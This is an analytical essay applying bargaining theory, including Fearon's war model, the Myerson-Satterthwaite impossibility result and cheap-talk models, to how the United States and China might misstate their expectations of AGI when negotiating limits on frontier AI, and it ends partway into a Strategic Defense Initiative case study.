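# Strategic misrepresentation of AGI expectations in international AI bargaining

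## How two states could trade over limits on frontier AI

International bargaining over artificial general intelligence (AGI) concerns the terms on which states, above all the United States and China, might agree to restrict the most capable AI systems. AGI means AI that matches people at most cognitive work, so that a single system could keep a company's accounts, write its software and plan its laboratory experiments. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

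Talks like these could one day produce a frontier limit, an agreed restriction on developing the most capable AI systems. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) gives the example of an agreement between the NATO members and China to cap the computing power used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents a draft treaty in which the United States and China lead a coalition and each independently checks the other's compliance.

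A state that accepts a limit on frontier AI gives up whatever further development would have brought. Two governments may estimate that loss very differently, and each has a reason to lie about its estimate. Such a lie is a form of strategic misrepresentation, in which a party misstates what it believes or wants in order to get better terms.

### What there is to trade

A state's AGI valuation is what it thinks unrestricted AGI development is worth to it, given how likely, how soon and how decisive it expects AGI to be. The valuation is high for a government that expects AGI within three years and thinks it will settle a rivalry with another great power, and low for one that expects a useful office technology some time after 2050.

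Two states can sometimes make a deal because they value frontier AI differently. A government sceptical of AGI believes it gives up little by accepting a frontier limit, and the other side can offer it things it values more, such as access to advanced chips or tariff relief. Similarly, a landowner who doubts there is oil under a field will give up the right to drill for a modest sum, and a neighbour who is sure of the oil and fears a blowout will gladly pay it. States have long traded different kinds of goods and concessions. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon noted that cash payments and links to other issues can in principle make almost any dispute divisible, citing the American purchases of Louisiana and Alaska.

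The neighbour in that story keeps the right to drill, but most proposed frontier limits bind both parties. A government that values AGI highly would lose a great deal by stopping its own work. It will offer something in return for a mutual limit only if it gains more from the other side's restraint than it loses from its own. This could be because it thinks it might lose the race, or that the winner's system might escape control. Otherwise it will want a limit that binds its rival harder. A limit can also bind the leader harder. In one scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an American company is far ahead and China threatens war. The resulting agreement mostly restricts the United States, and China may also get older AI models or a share of American growth.

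Chips are an awkward concession to offer because a state also needs them to build AGI. CNAS advises Washington to make sure that American technology does not aid Chinese AI development, which would rule out offering chips. Beijing may not want American chips that much either. When the United States relaxed its controls on sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing restricted imports to favour Chinese chipmakers, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026). A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review rejected, on principle, trading tariff truces and chip access for promises about AI risk. *Everyone Is Watching the Wrong AI Race*, a post by the consultancy Enodo Economics, argues that any binding rule would lock in one side's lead, so neither government will sign one that favours the other.

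Whether a deal is possible depends on each party's reservation price, the worst terms it would accept rather than have no deal. Harvard Business School Press' *Negotiation* describes this as the point at which you plan to walk away. If Beijing would sign a cap on training only in return for the removal of at least half of American tariffs, its reservation price is half. The bargaining window is the range of terms that both parties prefer to no deal. If Washington would remove up to three-quarters of the tariffs, the window runs from half to three-quarters.

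Commentators often say that Washington and the American labs expect more from AGI than Beijing does. Brookings describes the United States as "obsessed" with a race to AGI while Chinese firms work on efficiency, adoption and robots, and AEI's *China's AI Strategy* draws much the same contrast. Other China specialists dispute this view. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) finds that Beijing's modernization plans include AGI, and Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *China's Embodied AI*, treat China's work on robots as a different route to AGI.

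### Three things a state can misstate

A government's valuation of AGI consists mostly of two beliefs, accompanied by a fear. It helps to consider the three separately because a government can tell the truth about one and mislead about another.

Of the three, a government may find it easiest to lie about how likely and how near it thinks AGI is, because nobody can check a forecast until its date arrives. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke report in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, while American chief executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman predict it within a few years. Either view would also be convenient, since a government would call AGI close if it wanted large concessions in return for its restraint, and distant if it wanted to work undisturbed.

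Some strategists think that a state with sole possession of AGI could gain what Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way across every kind of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that this is technically possible, as does Fearon in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Fearon argues that AGI would be very unlikely to give any state either a reliable first strike against a well-hidden nuclear force or a near-perfect defence against one. North Korea's nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion despite its minuscule economy, and he expects the same logic to protect a state that reaches AGI second. A government that agreed with him could expect AGI next year and still think that getting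 there first would bring little military advantage.

A government's fear of its rival's AGI, or of an accident with anybody's, also matters. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe. Even if an AGI-enabled disarming strike is impossible, fear that a rival is about to carry one out could provoke an attack. Fear can also make a deal more likely. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a game. In the simplest version, both sides end up sabotaging each other. When the model includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or AI that escapes control, cooperation can become possible.

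A government that fears an accident therefore benefits from a frontier limit even if the other side offers no concessions. In a negotiation it would rather hide this, since the other side will offer little for an agreement it could get anyway. Outside the negotiation it may have the opposite motive, and play up the danger to persuade its rival to slow down.

This analysis applies to governments, but much of the loudest talk about AGI comes from outside them. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke observe that American companies invoke a race with China when they ask for energy infrastructure or lobby against regulation. The companies make those claims to a domestic audience and would have reason to make them whatever the White House believed. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke judged the Trump administration more sceptical about AGI than its predecessor. Expert opinion can become official opinion, however. Transformer's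 *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how ideas about AGI spread from research circles into the Biden administration. Brookings names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions in a Chinese industry that talks less about AGI, but their remarks do not commit the State Council. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by a research institute that works on AI risk, draws on both a vice-premier's speech at Davos and a standards committee's safety framework, which carry different authority.

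Rivals do not always distinguish between a company and its government. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military analysts who reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Officials in Beijing may likewise read a company's pitch to investors in California as a statement of American intent.

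### Why asking the rival does not help

Fearon's 1995 article was about war, but its argument fits any bargain in which both sides lose something if it fails. Because war is expensive, two rational states should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two parties must divide $100, and either can instead start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each party. This is each side's reservation price, so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. In general, if state A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost the two states *c*A and *c*B as shares of the stake, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B, a range as wide as the two costs combined.

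Most of this carries over if an unrestricted AI race takes the place of war, except that a race is not always wasteful. War always destroys something, which is why Fearon could show that a window exists under very broad conditions. A race is wasteful only if it uses up money or raises the risk of an accident or a conflict, and a government that expects neither may find no settlement worth signing. Optimism can also close the window. If each party in the $100 example is certain of victory, war is worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. Two governments would be in the same position if each were sure of reaching AGI first and sure that it would be decisive. Differing expectations therefore make a deal easier when one side expects little from AGI, and harder when each side expects to win.

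Private information makes it hard for the two sides to settle their differences by sharing what they know. It consists of facts about a party's own beliefs, values or plans that the other side cannot observe, such as test results from an unreleased model that only one government has seen. Fearon adopts the standard assumption that fully rational leaders with the same information would reach the same estimates. If they disagree, either one knows something the other does not, or their analysts have reasoned differently about a complicated world, which he counts as bounded rationality. Much of the disagreement about AGI is surely of the second kind, since people who read the same published results have very different expectations of what will follow. But a sceptical government cannot be sure of this, so when it receives a generous offer for its restraint, it ought to consider whether the buyer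 knows something it does not.

Both sides would gain from sharing the information, because it would reveal the window. Fearon's central claim is that they also have a motive not to share it honestly. In his model, state A makes a demand, and state B either accepts it or fights. If A knew B's reservation price, it would demand everything up to that point and B would accept. If A doesn't know it, a bigger demand gains more if B accepts but is more likely to lead to war. Under broad conditions, A's best choice carries some risk of war.

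Now suppose B can make an announcement before A moves, such as a foreign ministry's remark that AGI is decades away. The announcement is cheap talk if it requires no sacrifice, binds no one and cannot be checked. Fearon proves that cheap talk does not affect A's demand in any equilibrium in which A does not pick its demand at random. If some announcement led A to ask for less, B would make it whether or not it was true, so A would learn nothing from it.

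In 1914, German leaders discounted a true warning from Russia, which helped lead to war in Europe. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July that his government would accept neither threats nor military action against Serbia. German leaders gave such statements little weight. Three days earlier the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

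Washington would face the same difficulty if it asked Beijing what AGI was worth to it. If a high answer brought a bigger payment, Beijing would give a high answer whatever its true valuation, and the next section calculates the gain in a worked example. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed more generally in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, no procedure can guarantee that they will make every trade that would benefit both. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) applies this result to bargaining between AI agents.

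With AGI, it is uncertain whether a state would overstate or understate how much it values the technology. States in a crisis usually want to look tougher than they are, so a listener can discount their threats. Fearon also lists motives for concealment, such as fear of looking like the aggressor or of exposing a military weakness, and here these may matter as much as motives to exaggerate. The same government might exaggerate the value it places on AGI to win larger concessions for its restraint, and understate it so that its rival does not speed up.

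Even an honest government cannot always prove what it knows. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put the odds at even. Japan was willing to compromise, and Russia might have agreed if its leaders had seen the same evidence. But Japan would not have convinced them by saying that its army was good, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. A government would face a similar problem if it proved the strength of a secret AI system by showing how it worked.

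A costly signal can carry information because it is an act that a party with a different valuation would be unwilling to imitate. A government could send one by shutting down its largest training centres before any treaty required it, since a government that secretly expected AGI soon could hardly bear the loss. Fearon is pessimistic about words alone, but he allows two exceptions. Cheap talk can sometimes show that a party is ready to negotiate seriously, and states that deal with each other repeatedly can build a reputation for honesty. Patell and Guest doubt that reputation would be enough here. Reputation works because a state that breaks its word will need the others again, and a state that expects a lasting, decisive advantage from AGI may not expect to need them.

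## A worked example: the gains from misstating what AGI is worth

Suppose two states, A and B, are negotiating a mutual limit on frontier AI. A is convinced that AGI is close and will matter enormously, and B is sceptical. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes for simplicity that all signatories expect similar economic benefits from unrestricted AI, but A and B do not. Amounts below are in a single unit, which could stand for a billion dollars a year of tariff relief.

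Under the limit, B would give up AI work it values at 20. It would gain 10 because A would have to hold back too, and B worries a little about accidents and about being left behind. B therefore has a net loss of 10 from signing and needs at least that much in compensation. A would lose 60 and gain 100, since its greatest fear is that B reaches AGI first or loses control of a system on the way. A's net gain from signing is 40, so it will pay up to 40.

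The bargaining window runs from 10 to 40. An even split at 25 leaves each state 15 better off than it would be with no deal. The total gain is 30 at any price in the window, so both governments want to sign, but one wants a higher price and the other a lower one. Neither can observe the other's limit, so the price depends on what each believes that limit to be.

### Asking for more

Suppose A and B agree to split the difference between the limits they state. If B says it needs 25 and A believes it, the price rises to 32.5, halfway between 25 and 40. B gains 7.5 from the lie, and A loses the same amount. To make the lie plausible, B only has to say that the AI work it would give up is worth 35 to it, when the true figure is 20.

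A bigger lie would earn B more if it worked, and a claim of 39 would win it nearly the whole gain. But B does not know that A's limit is 40. Suppose B thinks A's limit is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 55 and expects A to state it honestly. If B is honest too, it gets a deal 82 per cent of the time and gains 9.2 on average, counting failed talks as zero. If it claims 25, it gets a deal only 55 per cent of the time, but it accepts that risk because better terms raise its average gain to 12.3, the most any claim can achieve. A's average gain falls from 9.2 to 4.1.

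A can also gain by lying. If A claims that it can pay only 20 and B is honest, the price is 15 and A saves 10. If both lie, B asks for 25 and A offers 20, so no deal appears possible and they forgo a surplus of 30.

| | A states its real limit, 40 | A claims it can pay only 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **B states its real need, 10** | Price 25. A gains 15, B gains 15 | Price 15. A gains 25, B gains 5 |
| **B claims to need 25** | Price 32.5. A gains 7.5, B gains 22.5 | No deal. Both gain 0 |

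Game theorists call this pattern chicken. Each state does best to lie only if the other is honest. In one equilibrium A always lies and B is honest, and in another B always lies and A is honest. In a third, A lies with probability 3/5 and B with probability 4/7, and the talks collapse about one time in three.

### Asking for less

Like the officials who set the price, those in A's government who decide how closely to inspect B's data centres will listen to B. They will reason that a state giving up something worth 35 has a strong motive to cheat, and will ask for more inspectors.

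Suppose B says instead that the limit costs it only 5. Since the limit also brings B 10, B is in effect saying that it would pay up to 5 to sign. The midpoint between −5 and 40 is 17.5, so B receives 7.5 less than if it had told the truth. B still gains from the lie if it secures light inspection that is worth more than 7.5 to B. To beat the successful exaggeration, which brought in 32.5, light inspection would have to be worth more than 15.

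It could well be worth that much, since inspectors in a data centre might see chip designs or military work unrelated to the treaty. But light inspection is also most valuable to a government that intends to cheat, so A has reason to scrutinise B's modest claims about AGI. Refusing inspectors is ambiguous as well. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* attributes states' acceptance of nuclear inspections to their strong belief in the danger, and cites President Kennedy's reported estimate that the Cuban Missile Crisis had at least a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war. By that reasoning, a sincere sceptic about AGI would also object to inspectors, because it would see no danger that justified the intrusion.

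B has other reasons to play down AGI. A government that seems to use AI mainly to run factories is a less obvious target for chip export controls than one that says it is about to build something decisive. B may also fear provoking a race.

A country also has reasons to exaggerate that are unrelated to compensation. One is deterrence, since a rival thinking about sabotaging B's data centres may hesitate if it believes B would treat the act as an attack on something vital. Another is prestige, since a country that seems to be in the running for AGI will find it easier to attract researchers and investors.

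B therefore gains by exaggerating AGI's value when its listener is about to pay, and by understating it when the listener is about to race or inspect. A government can tell different stories to different audiences, but A's trade negotiators and inspectors read the same speeches, which limits the lying somewhat. Each extra point that B claims to need raises the price by half a point. If it also brings inspection that leaves B half a point worse off, B gains nothing by lying in either direction.

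The more a government has to hide, the more it has to lose from inspection. The government with the most advanced secret programme therefore has the strongest reason to sound sceptical about AGI, while a real sceptic with nothing to hide can exaggerate AGI's value to get the money. Because B's claim could be too low or too high, A cannot correct it by subtracting a fixed amount.

### What the convinced state gains by sounding sceptical

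The more important A thinks AGI is, the more it expects to lose by stopping its own work and the more it expects to gain if B stops. If A persuaded B that it considers AGI half as important as it really does, A would seem to lose 30 and gain 50 from the limit, so it would seem willing to pay at most 20. This is the claim that saved A 10 in the table. If A instead exaggerated AGI's importance by 50%, the figures would be 90 and 150, A would seem willing to pay up to 60, and the midpoint would rise to 35.

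B, by contrast, can gain by overstating what AGI is worth. If B talks as if AGI mattered two and a half times as much as it believes, it appears to lose 50 and gain 25 from the limit, and so to need 25 to accept it. A convinced buyer therefore has reason to sound sceptical, while a sceptical seller has reason to sound convinced. An observer who took both at their word would think that A valued its own AI work at 30 and B valued its at 50, and would wrongly conclude that B valued its work more than A did.

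A could also reach the figure of 20 by misstating only one value. It could exaggerate what AGI is worth by claiming that its own work is worth 80 when the truth is 60, or play AGI down by claiming that it values B's restraint at only 80 when the truth is 100. So even if B knows that A wants to pay less, B cannot infer from this whether A is exaggerating AGI's value or playing it down.

A also has reasons to sound sceptical about AGI. B will inspect A too, and if B knew that A's programme was worth 60, it would expect A to be strongly tempted to cheat. A's alarm could persuade B that AGI is worth racing for, and so could a large offer of payment, because the size of the offer is evidence of what A believes.

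A does want B to take the dangers seriously. If A convinced B that an accident was likelier than B had thought, so that the limit was worth 20 to B, B would need no compensation. The midpoint would fall to 20 and A would save 5. But warnings about AGI's dangers also tend to suggest that it is powerful, and if B then raises its valuation of its own programme by the same 10, A saves nothing. A's leaders also need money from a legislature, and getting it may require them to say the opposite of what A's negotiators would like to say.

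### Why a better procedure does not remove the lies

Splitting the difference between stated limits is a crude rule, so it is natural to hope that a cleverer one would make honesty safe. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in general none can. They studied one seller with a single indivisible object and one buyer. In the AGI case B sells its signature and A buys it. Their conditions are as follows:

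- Each side knows its own valuation and knows only the probabilities of the other's. The two valuations are independent, so knowing one gives no clue to the other.
- Each valuation can fall anywhere in some interval, with no gaps, and the two intervals overlap. Nobody can therefore be sure in advance that a deal is worth making.
- Both sides care only about their average gain in money.
- Either can refuse to take part if it expects to lose by it, and no outsider adds money.

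Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the seller sells the object exactly when the buyer values it more, so some deals that would have benefited both sides must fail.

The proof covers every possible procedure, including ones with many rounds of offers, because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, there is an equivalent procedure in which each side privately reports its valuation to a coordinator, the coordinator carries out what would have happened in the original game, and neither side gains by lying. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore only had to examine procedures of this kind.

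*Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, a survey by Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), shows why making honesty safe leaves the coordinator short of money. One rule that makes honesty safe is for the coordinator to charge A the least B says it would accept, and to pay B the most A says it would pay. A's statement then affects whether there is a deal but not what A pays, so A has no reason to misstate it, and the same goes for B. With the numbers above, A pays 10 and B receives 40, so the coordinator loses 30, because each party receives the entire gain from the deal. The coordinator could charge both sides a fee for taking part, but the fee has to be small enough for the least interested buyer and seller to accept, and under the theorem's conditions it never covers the loss.

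If both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that the outside subsidy must be at least 1/6, which equals the expected gains from trade. Two rival great powers would have trouble finding anybody rich and neutral enough to pay it.

The theorem doesn't apply when its conditions aren't met, and some of the exceptions matter for AGI. If everyone knew that B would always accept 22 and A would always pay 25, any fixed price in between would suit both, and neither would have to reveal anything. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give a case with two possible valuations on each side. The seller values the object at 1 or 4 and the buyer at 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. If Beijing were known to be either wholly convinced of AGI or wholly dismissive, simple fixed terms might also work. But if every valuation in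 between has even a small chance, the impossibility result holds again.

Independence is the weakest assumption, because two governments that read much the same research will have related expectations. Ausubel and colleagues cite work showing that efficient trade may be possible when valuations are correlated. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) relaxes the assumption about money and finds that efficient trade is possible if each side's private information does not change its preferences too much. It is unclear how far either exception would help two states. The second may not apply, because private information about AGI could change a government's preferences a great deal.

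### How much the lies cost

The theorem shows that some deals must fail, and a classic example shows how many. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), Chatterjee and Samuelson studied a game in which the buyer and seller each submit a sealed offer. If the buyer's offer is higher than the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise they don't trade.

Suppose the seller's valuation *s* and the buyer's valuation *b* are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. The seller's price is no higher than the buyer's only if *b* exceeds *s* by at least 1/4. If both were honest, they would trade half the time. In this equilibrium they trade with probability ½ × (¾)² = 9/32, or about 28 per cent.

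Strategic bidding loses only the deals worth less than 1/4. Counting failed deals as zero, the average gain is 9/64, compared with 1/6 under honest bidding, so the two sides capture 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84 per cent. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no equilibrium of any other voluntary procedure does better in this case.

Suppose A and B play this game, and both limits could be anything between 0 and 60. B, which needs 10, asks for 21.7. A, which can pay 40, offers 31.7. They settle at 26.7, close to the honest split, because the two lies nearly cancel. If A could pay only 20, it would offer 18.3, and a deal worth 10 would fail. In the earlier failed deal, where B demanded 25 and A offered 20, the governments lost a surplus of 30 because both misstated their limits by more than they would in this equilibrium.

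The lies are also largest where the gains are largest. A seller with a valuation of 0 overstates it by 1/4, while one with a valuation of 3/4 does not overstate it at all. A buyer with a valuation of 1 understates it by 1/4. The seller of restraint who is most sceptical about AGI therefore exaggerates most, and the buyer who is most convinced understates its conviction most.

These figures come from one equilibrium, and the game has many others, some much less efficient. Real bargainers still seem to do reasonably well. In the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, people captured a large share of the gains and bid roughly as the equilibrium used here predicts. But people can keep exaggerating out of habit after the reason to do so is gone. In *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, people kept shading their bids even when honesty was their best strategy whatever the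 other side did. A government with a long tradition of hard bargaining might likewise go on overstating its needs under a treaty procedure designed to reward candour.

### What words can still convey

So far each side has made a binding offer, but governments mostly just talk. Fearon showed that cheap talk cannot change a rival's demand. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026) prove something similar in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*. They show that when a seller posts a price for a single good, neither side gains from talking first, however many rounds they talk.

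In their example, a buyer's valuation is $100 with probability 0.05, $50 with probability 0.30 and $10 with probability 0.65. The seller's cost is $40 with probability 0.4 and otherwise zero. With no talk, the seller always charges $50, so a buyer who would pay only $10 never buys, even when the good costs the seller nothing. The buyer then proposes a code in which one word means its valuation is $100 or $10 and another means it is $50. If the buyer kept to the code, the seller's average profit would rise from $11.90 to $15.60 and the buyer's average gain from $2.50 to $2.70. But a buyer who would pay $50 gains nothing by admitting it, and could use the first word to get a 60 per cent chance of buying for $10. The seller can foresee this, so it ignores the code and neither side gets the improvement.

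Talk is more informative when the two sides want some of the same things. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a firm that will give a new employee either a demanding job or an easy one. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the firm can believe her. If the demanding job pays more and she wants it whatever her ability, the firm learns nothing from what she says. B's statement about how much it needs is like the second case, because B wants A to believe a higher number whatever the truth is.

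Crawford and Sobel worked out the cases in between in 1982. Their speaker wants the listener to believe something a little above the truth. An exact statement cannot be credible, because the speaker would always exaggerate slightly. A vague statement can be, because the speaker could then exaggerate only by more than they want to.

Suppose B has private test results showing how likely an accident is, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A will slow its own work to a degree that matches the danger, and B would like A to slow by 0.1 more than that. B can credibly say either that the danger is small, meaning below 0.3, or that it is serious. A then slows by the midpoint of the range B names, which is 0.15 in the first case and 0.65 in the second. If B's results show a danger of 0.2, it would like A to slow by 0.3. B tells the truth because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than the 0.65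 it would get by lying. If B wanted A to slow by 0.25 or more beyond what A would choose, no dividing line would make B's statements credible, and A would learn nothing from them. Because both sides fear accidents, statements about danger have some credibility that statements about price do not, but only in broad categories.

A state can also be credible about which kind of concession it wants. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser find that cheap talk can help when there are several goods, when one side's information affects the other's valuation, and when the parties deal repeatedly. In one example, a dealer has a single car, red or blue, that cost $30. Half the buyers are enthusiasts who would pay $48 for their favourite colour and $46 for the other. The rest would pay $40 for their favourite and nothing for the other. If the buyer says nothing, the dealer charges $46 and sells only to enthusiasts.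 If the buyer names a favourite colour and the car matches, the dealer charges $40 and sells to everyone. The dealer's average profit rises from $8 to $9 and the buyer's average gain from $0.50 to $2, and no buyer does better by naming the wrong colour. By the same logic, A might believe B when it says it cares more about tariffs than about chips, but would still doubt B's figure for how much relief it needs.

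Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, found a role for talk even in haggling over price. Ausubel and colleagues note that in the sealed-offer game, with probability 7/16, at least one side knows before bidding that it will gain nothing, so it would be glad to discuss some other way of trading. A party that says it is keen to trade can expect worse terms, so it will say this only if it has a lot to gain and wants to make sure that talks go ahead. That makes the statement informative. On this reasoning, a government's announcement that it wants to negotiate over AI should count for more than anything it says about the price.

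Farrell and Rabin point out that there is always an equilibrium in which the listener ignores everything the speaker says, though they think people rarely behave that way. Most people start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Farrell and Rabin also report an experiment by Valley and colleagues in which bargainers who could talk captured more of the gains than Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit allows. Their explanation is that some people tell the truth even when it is not in their interest. It is unclear how many foreign ministry officials would do the same.

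### Doubt about who would win

Trade differs from a dispute between states because a buyer and seller may have no deal worth making, while war always wastes something. Fey and Ramsay adapted Myerson and Satterthwaite's method to crises in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), asking what could happen under any bargaining procedure that lets either state reject the terms and fight. Their states can refuse after seeing the terms and drawing conclusions from them, whereas Myerson and Satterthwaite's traders decide whether to take part before they know the terms.

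The answer depends on what the states are unsure about. Suppose first that everybody knows the odds of winning but not how much the other side minds fighting. Peace is then possible. If A would win with probability 0.6, both sides do better with a settlement giving A 60 per cent of the stake than with war, however much or little each minds fighting. But a settlement that is certain to avoid war must give a state the same expected share however resolved it is. Fey and Ramsay prove that if more resolved states do better than less resolved ones, there must be some chance of war. For AI talks, this suggests that an agreement certain to succeed cannot give B more for claiming that AGI is vital to it. If the claim brought B more with no risk of failure, B would make it whether or not it was true.

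Doubt about who would win is much harder to deal with. Suppose the strongest possible version of each state would expect to win with probability 0.7. A weaker state can pretend to be that strong to get the same terms, so a settlement that never fails has to satisfy the strongest version of both. Together they demand 1.4 times the stake, minus their combined costs of war. If those costs are less than 0.4 of the stake, the demands exceed the stake, and every bargaining procedure carries some risk of war. If the costs are 0.4 of the stake or more, at least one procedure always avoids war.

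An AGI valuation combines these two kinds of private information. One is how much a government minds giving up AI work, which resembles the cost of fighting. The other is what its laboratories have found and how likely it is to win a race, which resembles military strength. If each government might secretly have a strong lead, no procedure could guarantee preventing a race unless the race would be very wasteful.

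Private information about the facts can stop a deal even when everyone knows that both sides would gain. Ausubel and colleagues discuss George Akerlof's 1970 model of this problem, familiar from the example of a used car whose reliability only the seller knows. Suppose B's programme is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 40 to B, depending on how far its secret research has got, and that stopping it is always worth one and a half times as much to A. If A offers 30, B accepts only when its programme is worth 30 or less. The programmes A stops are then worth 15 to B on average, so A pays 30 for something worth 22.5 to it. A would also lose on average with any other positive offer, because B accepts only when its programme is worth no more than the offer. No procedure can make the deal work unless A values B's restraint at least twice as much as B values its programme. The earlier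 example with A and B avoided this problem because it treated the two valuations as separate tastes, when they are partly estimates of the same fact.

### What the models leave out

The sealed-offer game ends after one round, so with probability 7/32 the two sides learn from their offers that a deal would have benefited both but must walk away anyway. Governments would instead come back the next month. Ausubel and colleagues note that the impossibility theorem still holds when bargaining continues over time, and the loss then takes the form of delay. In most trades delay does little harm, but if A and B keep developing frontier AI while they talk, delay can use up what they are bargaining over.

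More competition would reduce these losses. Ausubel and colleagues report that in a model with many buyers and sellers, the amount by which each trader misreports shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of traders, and the lost gains shrink in inverse proportion to the square of that number. With ten times as many traders, the lost gains would be roughly a hundredth as large. But negotiations over limits on frontier AI have only two large participants, and neither can turn to another partner.

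A treaty also differs from a sale in that a party can later leave it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* predicts that signatories will revise their views of AI's risks and benefits faster than in other areas of policy, and suggests letting them withdraw with four months' notice. B could accept 25 a year, learn from its own laboratories in the second year that its programme is worth 80, and leave, so A would be wise to pay in instalments. The example, like Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, also assumes that each party knows its own valuation. A government negotiating over AGI will probably have only a vague idea of its valuation, and may learn more from the negotiation than it hides.

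The models also ignore any feelings the two sides have about each other. A might mark down an offer merely because B made it, which the rational bargainers in these models never do. The models treat each state as one person with one valuation, too. B's finance ministry may put the country's loss from the limit at 5 while its generals put it at 35, so A could hear both figures without anyone having lied.

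## The Strategic Defense Initiative: bargaining over an unbuilt technology

For much of the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union bargained over a missile shield that nobody had built. President Ronald Reagan announced the programme in a speech on 23 March 1983, saying it offered "a new hope for our children in the 21st century" (reprinted in National Institute for Public Policy, *From the Archive*, 2023). It was officially named the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and critics called it Star Wars. The two governments disagreed about its value, and so did people within each government.

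### The shield and its doubters

The long-term goal of the Strategic Defense Initiative was to end the threat from nuclear missiles. The GAO, Congress's audit agency, described a plan in which sensors in space and on aircraft would detect missiles, and interceptors in space and on the ground would destroy them before they reached the United States. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could do anything like this at the time. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, they had agreed to keep their missile defences very small, so that each could always retaliate and neither would dare to attack first.

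Many scientists doubted that a shield would work. The lasers and other beam weapons that Reagan's advisers hoped for were far from ready, and an attacker could swamp any defence with extra warheads and decoys. The Soviet Union had roughly 9,000 warheads on ballistic missiles, so a shield that stopped 95 per cent of them would still have let 450 through.

Soviet scientists had their own reasons to doubt SDI. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, based on the papers of a senior Soviet defence official, reports that Moscow abandoned a large laser programme in 1978 because it fell short of the requirements for intercepting a warhead. After Reagan's speech, a Soviet commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

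An imperfect shield could still worry Moscow. Suppose the United States struck first and destroyed 90 per cent of those 9,000 warheads on the ground. The Soviet Union could retaliate with 900, and the same shield would stop all but 45. Soviet leaders therefore saw SDI as an attempt to make a first strike possible. American intelligence analysts reasoned similarly about Soviet missile defences.

### What the factions wanted

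Soviet weapons designers welcomed SDI more than the scientists did, because they could ask for money for programmes to match it. In July 1985 the leadership approved their proposals for ground- and space-based defences, aiming to have the technology ready by 1995. Podvig finds that most of these projects already existed and that the designers had regrouped them under new names. He also finds that political leaders who feared an arms race in space were unsure they could control their own industry. An agreement that kept American tests in the laboratory would have helped them restrain it.

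Some of Reagan's advisers saw SDI as a bargaining chip. Robert McFarlane, who helped to launch the programme as deputy national security adviser, hoped to exchange it for deep cuts in Soviet missiles. Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, also wanted to trade limits on defences for cuts in offensive weapons. Soviet leaders might concede a great deal to stop SDI even if the shield would never have worked. But they would do so only if they thought the Americans meant to build it, so advisers who wanted to trade it away had little reason to publicise its defects.

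Other Americans, including the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, did not want to trade SDI away at all. Conservatives in Congress, including Dan Quayle and Jack Kemp, wanted a system soon. They told Reagan that spending ten more years on feasibility studies was "not politically sustainable" (Physics Today, 1987).

### One word at Reykjavik

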